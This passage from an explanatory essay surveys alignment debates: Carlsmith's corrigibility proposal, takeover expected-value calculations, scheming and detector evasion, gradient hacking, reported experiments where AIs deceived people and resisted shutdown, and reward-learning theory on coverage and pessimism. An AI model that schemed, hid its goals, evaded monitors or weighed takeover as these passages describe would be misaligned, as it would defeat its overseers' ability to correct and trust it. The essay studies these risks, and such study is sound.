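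The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from safe inputs. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do almost any task better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developers train it to leave the button alone, but it has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether it will press the button when it meets one, the developers can also leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then test it with them. If it leaves the button alone with all of these fans, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

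The example shows that an AI can resist a standing temptation in new situations. But the difference between Dolphins fans and Jets fans has nothing to do with the button, whereas a dangerous input is new because the AI now has a real chance of gaining power. The video game agent trained to collect a coin also did well until its situation changed in the one respect that mattered. Carlsmith accepts that the move to dangerous inputs may differ from every change that people can safely study, and that the third step may need conceptual progress that nobody has made.

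### Ways around a rule, and how much the rule should count

A common objection to controlling an AI with rules is that it will find the closest thing to the forbidden action that the rules still allow, which researchers call the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. For example, an AI that refuses to lie will look for a way to take over the world without lying, and any list of forbidden actions will have gaps. Carlsmith notes that the objection applies equally to an AI with perfectly human moral scruples, which would look for an honourable way to take over. Making an AI's concepts more human therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

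He replies that the danger depends on how many ways of taking over are open to the AI. An AI with thousands of easy ways will probably find one that breaks none of its rules. If security measures and the AI's own limits have closed most of them, its rules only have to cover the rest. He also thinks people can name the worst actions in advance, describe in general terms what makes them unacceptable, and use other AIs to look for loopholes in the instructions.

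One reader objected that this misses the original point of corrigibility, which was to avoid any conflict between an AI's goals and its rules. The reader thought current training would teach an AI to pursue results and only add rules on top of that. The reader proposed instead giving the AI the goal of keeping a particular person in control, so that it would obey and accept correction as part of pursuing that goal. If this worked, it would remove the conflict, but developers would then have to give the AI the right concept of keeping someone in control as its target, which is the harder standard Carlsmith hopes to avoid.

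An AI can also give a rule too little or too much weight. One that mildly dislikes lying may lie if the benefit is large enough. If its designers respond by making the ban absolute, the AI may become useless. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its next sentence would count as a lie. If the penalty for lying is 50, the expected penalty is 0.05, and the AI will write the sentence if doing so is worth more than that. If the penalty is infinite, the expected penalty is infinite too, so the AI will stay silent whatever the benefit. Carlsmith concludes that rules should have a large but finite weight, so designers have to find a suitable balance.

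Whether a finite weight is enough depends on everything else the AI cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it could always benefit from more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over but not necessarily enough. Put roughly, an AI with his four kinds of motive would attempt a takeover if

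pG − (1 − p)L − C > S

where p is the chance of success, G is how much the AI values the power it would gain, L is how much it dislikes failing, C is how much it objects to the methods, and S is the value it places on its best permitted option. Let G be 100, L be 20, C be 10 and S be 5. With a one in ten chance of success, the left side is −18 and the AI stays put. If success is certain, the left side is 90 and it goes ahead.

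In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared this to an office worker who could embezzle money. The company relies partly on the worker's honesty and partly on its accounts department and the law. He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares usually picture an AI so powerful that it would lose nothing by taking over, in which case even a slight wish for more would be enough to make it do so. If they are right about the AI's position, imperfect rules would provide little of the safety that Carlsmith expects from them. His case is therefore strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, which are the ones he most wants to use for safety research.

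### Good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test

An AI that wanted power might follow instructions during testing so that people would trust it. This is usually called *scheming*. Carlsmith considers it the hardest part of the problem, because a competent schemer tries to behave exactly as a safe AI would. Small mistakes on the first step may be harmless, since an AI that developers accidentally reward for cheating won't necessarily want to kill anyone, but an undetected schemer leaves much less room for error.

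Carlsmith suggests that scientists can study the ingredients of scheming in isolation, such as an AI's awareness that it is being tested. They can also deliberately train models to scheme and see whether their detection methods work. They should keep some of these methods out of training, because an AI that is penalized whenever a detector catches it may learn to evade the detector. He remains very worried that none of this will be enough for AIs that are much more capable than people.

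Carlsmith takes some comfort from the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers had seen by late 2025. AIs had deceived people and resisted shutdown in experiments, but mostly to complete a task, be helpful or stay in operation. He had not seen an AI reason that its favourite world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore scheme to bring that world about. This is modest evidence against one route to scheming, and he notes that the pattern could change quickly.

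A questioner asked Carlsmith how lessons from AIs that don't scheme could be trusted for AIs that might, and he answered that they couldn't. Researchers would have to rule out scheming by other means before relying on what they had learned about generalization. His lower standard for an AI's values therefore doesn't make it easier to tell whether an AI that might be scheming meets it.

He also points out that the best-known analogies in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* don't involve scheming. People who use contraception never hid their motives. An experimenter could have offered condoms to early humans and discovered that they didn't care about having as many descendants as possible. Developers can run enormous numbers of such experiments on AIs, so motives that are wrong but not hidden should be much easier to discover than the example of evolution suggests.

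### Whether greater ability always brings radically new situations

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no experiment on today's AIs can cover the options a superintelligence would have, because its every choice would be extreme compared with its training. Carlsmith thinks this treats becoming more capable and gaining access to dangerous options as a single change, when developers may be able to separate them. He proposes that developers increase an AI's abilities only when it has no dangerous options either before or after the increase. They would then test it thoroughly at its new level before exposing it to dangerous inputs, without changing its abilities again.

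In the December talk, Carlsmith explained the idea using the example of a computer emulation of a human brain. People could get to know the emulated person well before trusting them with something important. It would be foolish to give them an untried drug that raised their intelligence and altered their psychology just as they started the job.

Developers might also be able to keep training an AI after release by grading a small random sample of its tasks. If the AI can't tell which tasks they will grade, the ungraded ones look just like its training, even though some may give it a real chance to do harm. This would narrow the gap between safe and dangerous inputs, provided that people, with help from other AIs, can still judge the work correctly.

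An AI's good behaviour also does not have to survive unlimited growth in its abilities. If an AI could become superintelligent by escaping and rewriting itself, only the weaker AI at the start would have to refuse to do so. Carlsmith expects approved improvements to come in generations, with each trustworthy generation helping people to build and check the next. A questioner worried that this would fail in the long run, because an AI that accepts changes to its values might accept one that made it less corrigible, while an AI that resists changes would stay as it was. Carlsmith replied that people and corrigible AIs could keep counteracting this tendency, and that corrigible AIs might only be needed until something better replaced them.

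Carlsmith himself describes a limit to the proposal to test at a fixed level of ability. As AIs become more capable, fewer inputs are safe. A superintelligent AI good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on ordinary computers. Hardly any safe settings would then remain for testing it.

Developers also have to be willing to wait. Another questioner described a company making very rapid progress. Its AIs have just invented a new kind of system that learns in a different way, a rival country stole its current model two months ago, and its managers want a million copies of the new system running its research as soon as possible. Carlsmith conceded that a fundamentally new kind of AI would be a very good reason to fear that old safety methods would stop working. He added that a jump in ability could lead to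 scheming even without a new kind of AI. His proposal shows that a huge leap into unfamiliar situations isn't inevitable, but competition could still lead a company to make one.

### Predicting good behaviour and verifying it

Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers revives a 2019 disagreement between the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and John Wentworth in the comments on Grace's post. Wentworth argued that nobody knows how to measure whether an AI's values are close to human ones. Two descriptions of a good future might seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in the AI's representation of the world, or the reverse.

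Shah replied that machine learning seems good at working out which things are alike. Trained systems work well at recognizing objects and speech, while simple handwritten rules break easily. He blamed the strange mistakes of image classifiers on limited data. He predicted that a system trained on many more images, along with touch, sound and interaction with objects, would have roughly the same concept of a tree as people do, though it might not know about Christmas trees.

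Wentworth came to agree about trees, but he didn't expect the same to hold for human values, and he wanted a way to check. Shah answered that he was predicting what would happen and wasn't claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth thought this made the prediction useless for AI safety. He compared the situation to designing the longest bridge in the world. Even if a study of millions of existing bridges suggested that a larger version of a standard design would probably stand, no responsible engineer would build it without running simulations, because studying the old bridges reveals little about what might go wrong at the new size.

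Another participant objected that if the world survives, it won't matter whether anybody verified the design. That is true afterwards, but engineers have to decide whether to open a bridge before they know whether it will stand. Shah pointed out that predictions like his still help people decide how worried to be and which research to fund. He also thought an AI was reasonably likely to go wrong if its abilities grew while its learned model of human values stayed fixed, though he expected real systems to keep learning. He preferred an AI that tried to help, as a personal assistant does without a full account of their employer's values. Wentworth doubted that this avoided the difficulty, because developers would still need to specify what it means for a person to want something.

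Wentworth's standard is better for deciding whether to expose a particular AI to a dangerous input, because nobody can repair a failure afterwards. Carlsmith's third step comes close to that standard by requiring good reason for confidence before the exposure. But it requires confidence only about what the AI will do on the inputs it will meet, so an AI could pass without anyone showing that its concepts match human ones.

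## The view that imperfect values are enough if they can be corrected

Wentworth wanted verification in advance because nobody can undo the collapse of a bridge. Katja Grace thinks AI may leave more room for repairs. In the 2019 post that Shah and Wentworth were debating, she doubted that slightly wrong values would ruin the world, because machine learning produces milder mistakes than writing down values by hand, and because people can fix many of the remaining mistakes if AI gains influence gradually. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) developed both points within a longer list of gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival.

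### Faces without noses

Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples each remove one part of human value entirely, which reveals little about smaller errors. A face also looks wrong without a nose, but while someone drawing from memory, such as a child, might forget the nose, a system trained on many photographs almost never does. Grace looked through a website of computer-generated faces and found hardly any that were badly misshapen, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She suspects that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept Yudkowsky's conclusion after the methods changed.

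Grace also asks how close an AI's values need to be. People would probably still disagree with one another after long reflection, so human values cover a region. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a given person could expect the future to go about as well as if other people were in charge. A larger region around it contains values that are acceptable as long as the incentives are right, since even quite malicious people mostly behave when they wouldn't benefit from misbehaving. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for very capable AIs. She thinks training could produce values in the safe region, especially with more data, because people also seem to learn many of their values from examples and may make errors about as large as an AI's.

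The comparison with faces is good evidence about which errors training tends to produce, but weaker evidence that people would notice the bad ones. A subtly wrong idea of fairness, unlike a missing nose, might pass every test. An AI that learns values from human behaviour also needs some way to tell those values from people's mistakes. The comparison is also limited because generating a typical face doesn't involve searching for an extreme one. Grace concedes in a note that the safe region might have no width in some directions, in which case any error in those directions would be catastrophic.

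### A race between error and correction

Grace's second argument could hold even if the errors are large. If an AI suddenly took over the world, its values would be fixed. But if AI systems gradually became a large part of how the world works, people could keep modifying them, changing their roles and building new ones. The outcome would then depend on how strongly the errors pushed the world off course and how strongly people pushed back. Grace said she had seen little analysis of either, and that neither looked obviously bad to her.

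A toy calculation shows what the race depends on. Let E be the total harm that AI systems' mistaken values are doing. It grows by a factor g each year as the systems spread, and then people remove a share c of it. After a year, the error is

g × (1 − c) × E

If E starts at 100, grows by 20% a year and people remove a quarter of it each year, it shrinks by 10% a year and reaches about 35 after ten years. If they remove only a tenth, it grows by 8% a year and reaches about 216. The error stays bounded only if c is at least 1 − 1/g:

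| Yearly growth of the error | Share people must remove each year |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 17% |
| 50% | about 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 900% | 90% |

Delay can also make correction fail. If people remove a quarter of the error only every second year, the error grows by 44% between corrections and is 8% larger after each correction than it was after the previous one.

Even a bounded error can become too large to correct. Suppose the error starts at zero, new systems add one unit every year on top of the 20% growth, and people remove a quarter of the total at the end of each year. The error just before each correction would then level off at 10 units. If people lose the ability to correct anything once the error passes 6, they lose it in the ninth year. If they removed a third each year instead, the error would never go above 5.

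Real errors don't come in units and may not grow or shrink at steady rates. But the calculation shows why Grace treats the question as one of measurement, and why the accuracy of an AI's values can't answer it alone. In their 2020 analysis of incomplete proxies, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also consider people who keep updating the proxy as its effects appear.

Grace's main evidence that people can win such races comes from existing institutions. She takes the standard argument for AI catastrophe and replaces the AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and don't share human values exactly, so the argument seems to imply that they will destroy humanity. In practice they cause problems, but law, social pressure and rival organizations mostly keep those problems manageable. She concludes that people who make the original argument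 need to explain what makes AI different.

One answer is that today's powerful actors hold each other in check because none is much stronger than all the others. A commenter on the 2019 post noted that no government has eliminated dissent and no army has ended terrorism. An AI more powerful than most other actors combined would not face the same limits, even if it gained that power slowly.

### When no single mistake matters much

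In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes conditions under which correction would work. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care instead about its average behaviour over periods much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, no AI can seize resources or corrupt its own training before retraining changes its behaviour.

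If an AI's values can be corrected, designers don't have to anticipate difficult cases, because they can train it on the decisions that actually arise. The AI may do badly for a while when it starts meeting new kinds of situations, but the new data will improve it, and the harm in the meantime is small. Its values have to become accurate about the situations it encounters, but designers can leave errors about other situations uncorrected until the AI reaches them.

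Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

Leaving aside a constant factor, if ρ is 1 and k is 10, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The average loss falls because the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But if the loss from a single decision could reach a billion, the same formula would allow a total loss far greater than people could accept.

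Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems but not for large neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also assumes that people can score each decision correctly, which he admits they can't, since it may take years to learn whether a decision was good.

He doesn't think low stakes are safe, either. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what the AI was doing, the world could still deteriorate one piece at a time. In terms of the toy calculation, people can't remove errors they don't recognize, however slowly those errors grow.

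### AI that helps with its own correction

High stakes are less dangerous if the AI lets people make the important decisions. In the comments on Grace's post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that an AI which understood and respected people's desire for control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then still change course even if the AI had become powerful very quickly.

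Suppose a household robot wrongly concludes that the family would like the garden paved over. If it asks first, they say no and the garden stays as it is. But the robot still has to recognize which actions it should ask about. If it regards felling a hundred-year-old tree as routine maintenance, it won't ask. Byrnes's proposal therefore requires an AI to judge accurately which actions are drastic, rather than which are best. That is probably easier, but the AI still has to do it in unfamiliar situations.

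Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, goes further and argues that an AI with roughly the right attitude will help people improve it. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps its overseers find and fix mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any distortion in them, whereas a corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows the overseer would like the approximation to get better.

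Christiano concludes that there is a *broad basin of attraction*, a range of starting points from which an AI's values tend to move towards acceptable ones. He compares the AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. He also thinks the starting requirement is modest, because an AI doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they want the off switch to work and don't want it to lie to them. A smarter AI, in his view, should predict this better.

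The AI has to value its overseer's control for the right reason. Christiano warns that if it accepts correction only because it believes it shares the overseer's long-term goals, a slight difference between those goals could make the two adversaries. He also grants that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin of corrigibility, and that an AI that learned to be corrigible might not stay corrigible on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Yudkowsky has raised a related worry that an AI could seem corrigible while it was weaker than people, then apply the same principle in some extreme way once it was smarter. Christiano expects the principle to shape the AI's reasoning at every step, rather than being a rule it could reinterpret later.

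Another participant in these debates compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reprogram only by radio. They can replace almost any part of its software, including the language in which it accepts commands, and fix a clumsy update with a better one. But if an update stops the probe from receiving commands, they can't fix it. The comparison supports Christiano's idea that many flaws are harmless, but it also shows that no flaw can be allowed to stop the AI from receiving corrections.

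### Errors that hide from correction

Evan Hubinger, a researcher known for his work on deceptive AI, thought Grace's argument held for AIs that openly pursue a slightly wrong goal, but not for AIs that scheme. When an honest AI's goal departs from the intended one, the difference shows up in its behaviour, so training reduces it. A scheming AI behaves well in training whatever its goal is, so training doesn't keep its goal close to the intended one, and the goal could be completely wrong. The AI might also act during training to prevent changes to its goal, which researchers call *gradient hacking*.

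Hubinger added that an AI could become deceptive after its release. It might have a slightly wrong goal but not think of deceiving anyone until it noticed that deception would help or a rival AI suggested it. Good behaviour early in deployment therefore doesn't guarantee that people will be able to correct the AI later.

Grace concedes that she expects training to bring an AI's values close to human ones only if developers avoid creating a deceptive AI. Her case for gradual correction depends on the same condition, because a deceptive AI would hide errors in its values and resist correction. Those errors might still be small, but developers would no longer have evidence that they were.

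### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished imperfectly aligned AIs from catastrophically misaligned ones. He argued that there is plenty of evidence that AIs sometimes fail to do what people intended, but much less that they will try to take over. He also rejected arguments based on what most possible goals are like, comparing them to expecting someone who is aiming a gun at a target to miss because most directions they could fire in would miss.

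MacAskill offered the example of a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips, but for which each additional paperclip matters less. It might prefer a guaranteed salary to a risky attempt at seizing everything. If it values resources by their square root, a salary of 100 units has a value of 10 to the AI, and control of the world, at 10,000 units, has a value of 100. If it expects people to pay the salary with 90% probability and expects a takeover to succeed with 5% probability, the salary has an expected value of 9 and the takeover 5, so the AI takes the job despite its terrible values.

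Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bensinger agreed that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, but repeated the book's argument that new options would make today's tolerable faults dangerous. He also pointed out that seizing control is sometimes the cautious choice. If the paperclip AI thought there was only a 40% chance that people would keep their word, perhaps because they might replace it with a newer model, the salary would be worth 4 and the takeover would be the better bet.

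Bensinger doesn't think slow progress removes the danger. He describes a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. There is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the ruler may learn little from the general's earlier loyalty about what he will do then. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and stop him from plotting, the method he used would have to keep working once a coup could succeed.

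Christiano has proposed a more hopeful comparison with animal breeding. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay friendly across the range of behaviour seen today. The process might keep working far beyond present human abilities if the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran each later round. MacAskill, like Carlsmith, expects each generation of AI to help align the next. A critic of the breeding comparison objected that breeders cannot test how an animal would behave as emperor of the galaxy.

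The pace of AI progress affects this disagreement. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI does all AI research, developers will make as much progress in one year as they would in three to five years at current rates. He puts the chance of much faster progress at perhaps 10–20%. In the toy calculation, if each year's worth of progress increases the error by 20%, four years' worth in one year would roughly double it. To keep the error from growing, people would then have to remove 52% of it a year instead of 17%. With ten years' worth in one year, they would have to remove 84%. AI labour could also speed up the corrections, but only if people could trust it.

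Max Harms, who studies corrigibility at MIRI and defended the book, changed his mind about part of MacAskill's argument. He had assumed that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real chance to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. He came to think that an AI close enough to being corrigible might pass up such a chance, and that patient work could then make it more corrigible. He remained pessimistic because he didn't expect AI companies to be careful enough. His concession shifts the dispute away from whether imperfect alignment is always catastrophic and toward whether developers will build an AI that is close enough to being corrigible.

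The two sides also defend claims of different strength. Clara Collier, another critic of the book, explained in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that she thought gradual progress gave people a reasonable chance of a good outcome, though she wasn't predicting one. The book needed to rule out that chance to show that everyone would die. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, considers that frighteningly high and wants governments to have the option of slowing AI development.

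To show that correction is likely to work, Grace and MacAskill would need evidence that people can detect serious faults before those faults become irreversible, and that the repairs will hold when the AI gains new options. They would also need evidence that companies will wait for the repairs. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would need to show that at least one AI will probably want to end human control and do so before anyone stops it. Carlsmith's standard of safe instruction-following falls between the two positions, since it allows strange values but requires confidence before the AI meets a dangerous input.

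### Mistakes that become permanent

Even when correction works as intended, it can leave the world with the wrong values. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that the people overseeing a corrigible AI may be mistaken about what they would value after careful thought. They might give too much weight to the religion or ideology of their time, or avoid arguments against their beliefs and reward others for moral certainty. They might also make innocent mistakes when powerful AI offers them new experiences and new ways to change their own minds.

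Suppose what people want now lies 3 units from what they would want after such reflection. An AI that accepts every correction will end up 3 units away too. Dai argues that for the outcome to be good, the people and the AI together must also tend to move towards better values. But if human values have their own broad basin of attraction, other approaches could also benefit from it, including an AI that tries to learn human values directly. Christiano's argument would then give less reason to prefer corrigible AI.

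One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, so that people would reach good values if they reasoned carefully. Dai doubted they would be careful enough. He estimated, generously in his view, that the equivalent of three people worldwide were working full-time on how humanity should reason about such questions in connection with AI. Another commenter replied that bad values are a lasting disaster only if something locks them in, and that keeping AI corrigible helps prevent this. Dai wasn't persuaded, because overseers who dislike having their beliefs challenged could use an obedient AI to stop anyone from ever challenging them.

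Grace had considered permanence in 2019. She thought that by the time AI controlled most decisions, repeated correction might have brought its values close enough to produce what people today would call a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable. Dai worries, as he also wrote in the comments on her post, that advanced AI may be humanity's last good opportunity to get its values right. Even if AI improved on the present, people might never be able to fix whatever was still wrong.

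## How errors in a learned reward turn into bad outcomes

Grace describes a race between error and correction, but takes the harm from mistaken values as given. For an AI that maximizes a learned reward, a short derivation relates that harm to errors in the reward. The same derivation would apply if the AI acquired other values in training and maximized those instead.

### The basic bound

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Let π* be the best available policy by the true reward, and π̂ the policy that scores highest by the learned reward. J(π, R) is again the long-run score of policy π under reward R, here taken as an average per step. The regret is J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R). Adding and subtracting the learned scores of both policies splits it into three parts:

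regret = [J(π*, R) − J(π*, R̂)] + [J(π*, R̂) − J(π̂, R̂)] + [J(π̂, R̂) − J(π̂, R)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher learned score than π̂. The last bracket is the amount by which the learned reward overrates the policy the AI chose. Dropping the middle bracket and ignoring the signs of the errors gives

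regret ≤ average error on the states π̂ visits + average error on the states π* visits

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for language models whose training also penalizes them for departing from a reference model. The penalties cancel, leaving the same two kinds of error.

For the robot that bleached the parquet, the learned reward was 8 points too high for the bleached floor and correct for the vacuumed one, so the regret is at most 8. The actual regret was 7. The one-point difference comes from the middle bracket, since the learned reward was 9 for bleaching and 8 for vacuuming.

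The bound has to include the best policy's states because an AI can also do badly by passing over something good. If the learned reward gave vacuuming 2 instead of 8 and was right about everything else, the robot would leave the dust, an outcome worth 3 to the family. The learned reward would be accurate about the only state the robot visits, but the regret would still be 8 − 3 = 5.

The bound excludes errors about states that neither policy visits, but only once the AI has chosen its policy. If the learned reward had overrated a third policy by enough, the AI would have chosen that one, and the bound would have included the error in full.

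### A rare error with a large effect

Suppose an AI chooses among outcomes A, B and X, whose true rewards are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The learned reward is correct for A and B but assigns 1 to X. In the data developers use to check the learned reward, 50% of outcomes are A, 49.9% are B and 0.1% are X, so the average error is 0.001.

If the AI can't reach X, it chooses B and its regret is 0. If it can reach X, it chooses X and its regret is 0.8. The average error is the same in both cases, so developers can't use it to predict which case to expect.

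There are also cases in between. Suppose the AI can reach X, but developers limit how many times more often a policy may produce any outcome than the data do. The AI will produce X as often as the limit allows and B the rest of the time:

| Limit on the increase | Largest share of X | Regret | Limit × average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 100 times | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
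| 1,000 times | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The last column is the bound because the learned reward is right about B and the best policy contributes no error. In general, a policy's average error is at most C times the average error in the data, where C is the largest ratio of how often the policy produces an outcome to how often that outcome appears in the data. Researchers use this ratio to measure coverage. A small average error in the data is reassuring when C is 2, but may offer very little reassurance when C is 1,000.

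Some common methods limit the ratio as a side effect. In *best-of-N* sampling, where a learned reward picks one of a language model's N answers, no answer can become more than N times as common as before. If one answer in 1,000 is overrated enough to win whenever it appears, the chance of picking such an answer is about 1% with 10 answers, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can compete with a better policy if N is large enough compared with that policy's coverage ratio. Developers therefore need enough answers to find a good one, but each extra answer makes it more likely that an overrated one wins. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options, limit the ratio deliberately, and penalties for departing from a reference policy have a similar purpose.

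These bounds describe the worst case, which may not occur. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that letting policies move further from a starting point increases the error they might exploit, but the newly reachable policies may still avoid the regions where the learned reward is wrong.

### Covering one good policy or every policy

Coverage matters most in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system has to learn from a fixed set of records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a hospital, which can't run new experiments on past patients, and a driving company, which can't put an unsafe controller on the road to collect better data.

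In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) distinguish two demands on such records. All-policy coverage requires a modest ratio for every policy the system might follow, while single-policy coverage requires it only for one good policy. In the example with A, B and X, the best policy, which always produces B, has a ratio of about 2, while the policy that always produces X has a ratio of 1,000, so the data provide single-policy coverage but not all-policy coverage.

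*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, notes that all-policy coverage is hard to achieve in the board game Go, where almost any position can arise under some policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such coverage may be unnecessary, because the system only has to find one nearly optimal policy, not evaluate every policy.

The demand can be relaxed only so far. If the best policy does something that never occurs in the records, its ratio is infinite. In that case, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee better results than the policy that produced the records. For example, a hospital can't learn from its records alone that a treatment is best if it has never tried that treatment.

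### Why pessimism needs less coverage

Single-policy coverage can be enough if the system is pessimistic about options that the data represent poorly. It subtracts a penalty from each option's estimated reward, with larger penalties for options that have fewer records. If the penalties are large enough, it is almost certain that none of the lowered estimates exceeds the true reward.

This removes the last bracket in the derivation, because the system no longer overrates the policy it chooses. Regret can now come only from underrating the best policy, and that error is small if the data cover the best policy well. Poor data on other policies only make those policies look worse than they are.

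Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty √(L/2n), where n is the number of records of an option and L depends on the number of options and the confidence required. With three options and 95% confidence, L is about 4.8. Suppose there are 1,000 ratings, and X's score of 1 comes from a single rating, entered by mistake. The penalty is about 0.07 for A and B and 1.55 for X. Subtracting it leaves scores of 0.53 for A, 0.73 for B and −0.55 for X, so the system chooses B.

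Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a system that picks the option with the highest estimated reward can have an expected regret of almost 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the best option accounts for more than 90% of the records. With their pessimistic penalty, the regret shrinks roughly as √(C/N), where C is the best option's coverage ratio and N is the number of records, so four times as much data halves it. The penalized system also does nearly as well as any other option the data cover well, which is useful if the best option is missing from the data.

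Copying the most common choice in the records can work better than pessimism. If the best option makes up more than half of the records, the expected regret from copying falls exponentially as records accumulate. But copying fails completely when poor choices are more common, and people may not know which case applies.

The penalty also protects only against errors caused by too little data. Suppose there were a million ratings and all 1,000 people who rated X had been fooled. X's penalty would fall to 0.05, and the system would choose it with a score of 0.95 after the penalty. Pessimism therefore can't replace accurate human judgement about the outcomes an AI is likely to seek out.

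### Coverage when people compare answers

Developers usually train language models on people's choices between answers, not on numerical scores. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this in a simplified setting where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. An ordinary system finds the weights that best fit the comparisons and then maximizes the resulting reward. Its expected regret can be at least 0.1 in a suitably chosen problem with only four answers, however many comparisons it has.

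Their pessimistic system keeps every set of weights that fits the comparisons reasonably well. It scores each policy by the least favourable of these sets and picks the policy with the highest score. In the same problem, its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. The data need to cover only the target policy. Specifically, they must cover how that policy's answers differ from some common baseline, because comparisons reveal differences in reward, not absolute levels.

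The two main ways of training on comparisons also need different coverage. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers fit a separate reward, then use it to score new answers the model generates during training. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward and adjusts the model to favour the answers people chose. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs coverage of all policies. In their example, the data include only two of three possible answers. A model trained with DPO can fit people's preferences between those two almost perfectly and still give some probability to the third, because nothing in the data discourages it.

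Reinforcement learning from human feedback can work with data that covers only the policies near the reference model, because developers apply the penalty for departing from that model to the new answers. The regret is then at most roughly C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data and C is the largest coverage ratio among those nearby policies. Song and colleagues suspect that covering only the best policy wouldn't be enough here without explicit pessimism. The usual penalty depends on an average, which can stay small even when one ratio is huge. If a model gives 1% of its answers to something the reference model produces once in 100 million, the ratio is a million but the measured departure is only about 0.13.

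More recent work disagrees about how much pessimism is worthwhile. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that both methods treat the learned reward as exact, so they favour an answer whose estimated reward is slightly higher even if that estimate is far less certain. The paper adds pessimism to DPO, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves best-of-N sampling in a simplified setting. By contrast, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a system can learn efficiently by acting on its best estimate of the reward, which takes much less computation, as long as the data meet a coverage condition. These results are compatible, but developers can safely skip pessimism only if they have reason to think their data meet that condition.

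Another approach is to choose better data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) requires the labelled answers to cover a range of policies, from the one the learned reward favours to the one the true reward favours. Nobody knows the true reward, so the method tries to cover this range for every reward developers consider plausible. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses training in rounds, where people compare answers from the latest version of the model. Each round can improve coverage of the answers that matter in the next.

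All these ratios can overstate the problem, because they treat every answer as unrelated to the others. Song and colleagues also simulated 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numbers that determined its true reward. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the answers, and both methods raised the probability of the best answer even though it wasn't among the 50. In a second simulation, where the answers had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of answers outside the data without any information about whether they were good.

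Rohin Shah's optimism about machine learning depends on real situations resembling the first simulation. If they do, an AI can be accurate about many states missing from its data. But the first simulation gave the system exactly the features that determined the reward, and developers can't assume that a real model has the right features.

### When a learner leaves the expert's path

The same gap between training data and visited states appears when a system learns by copying an expert. Suppose a robot learns to carry a tray through a restaurant by watching a waiter. It makes few mistakes on the waiter's usual route, but one wrong turn can take it somewhere the waiter never went, where it has nothing to copy and may keep making mistakes.

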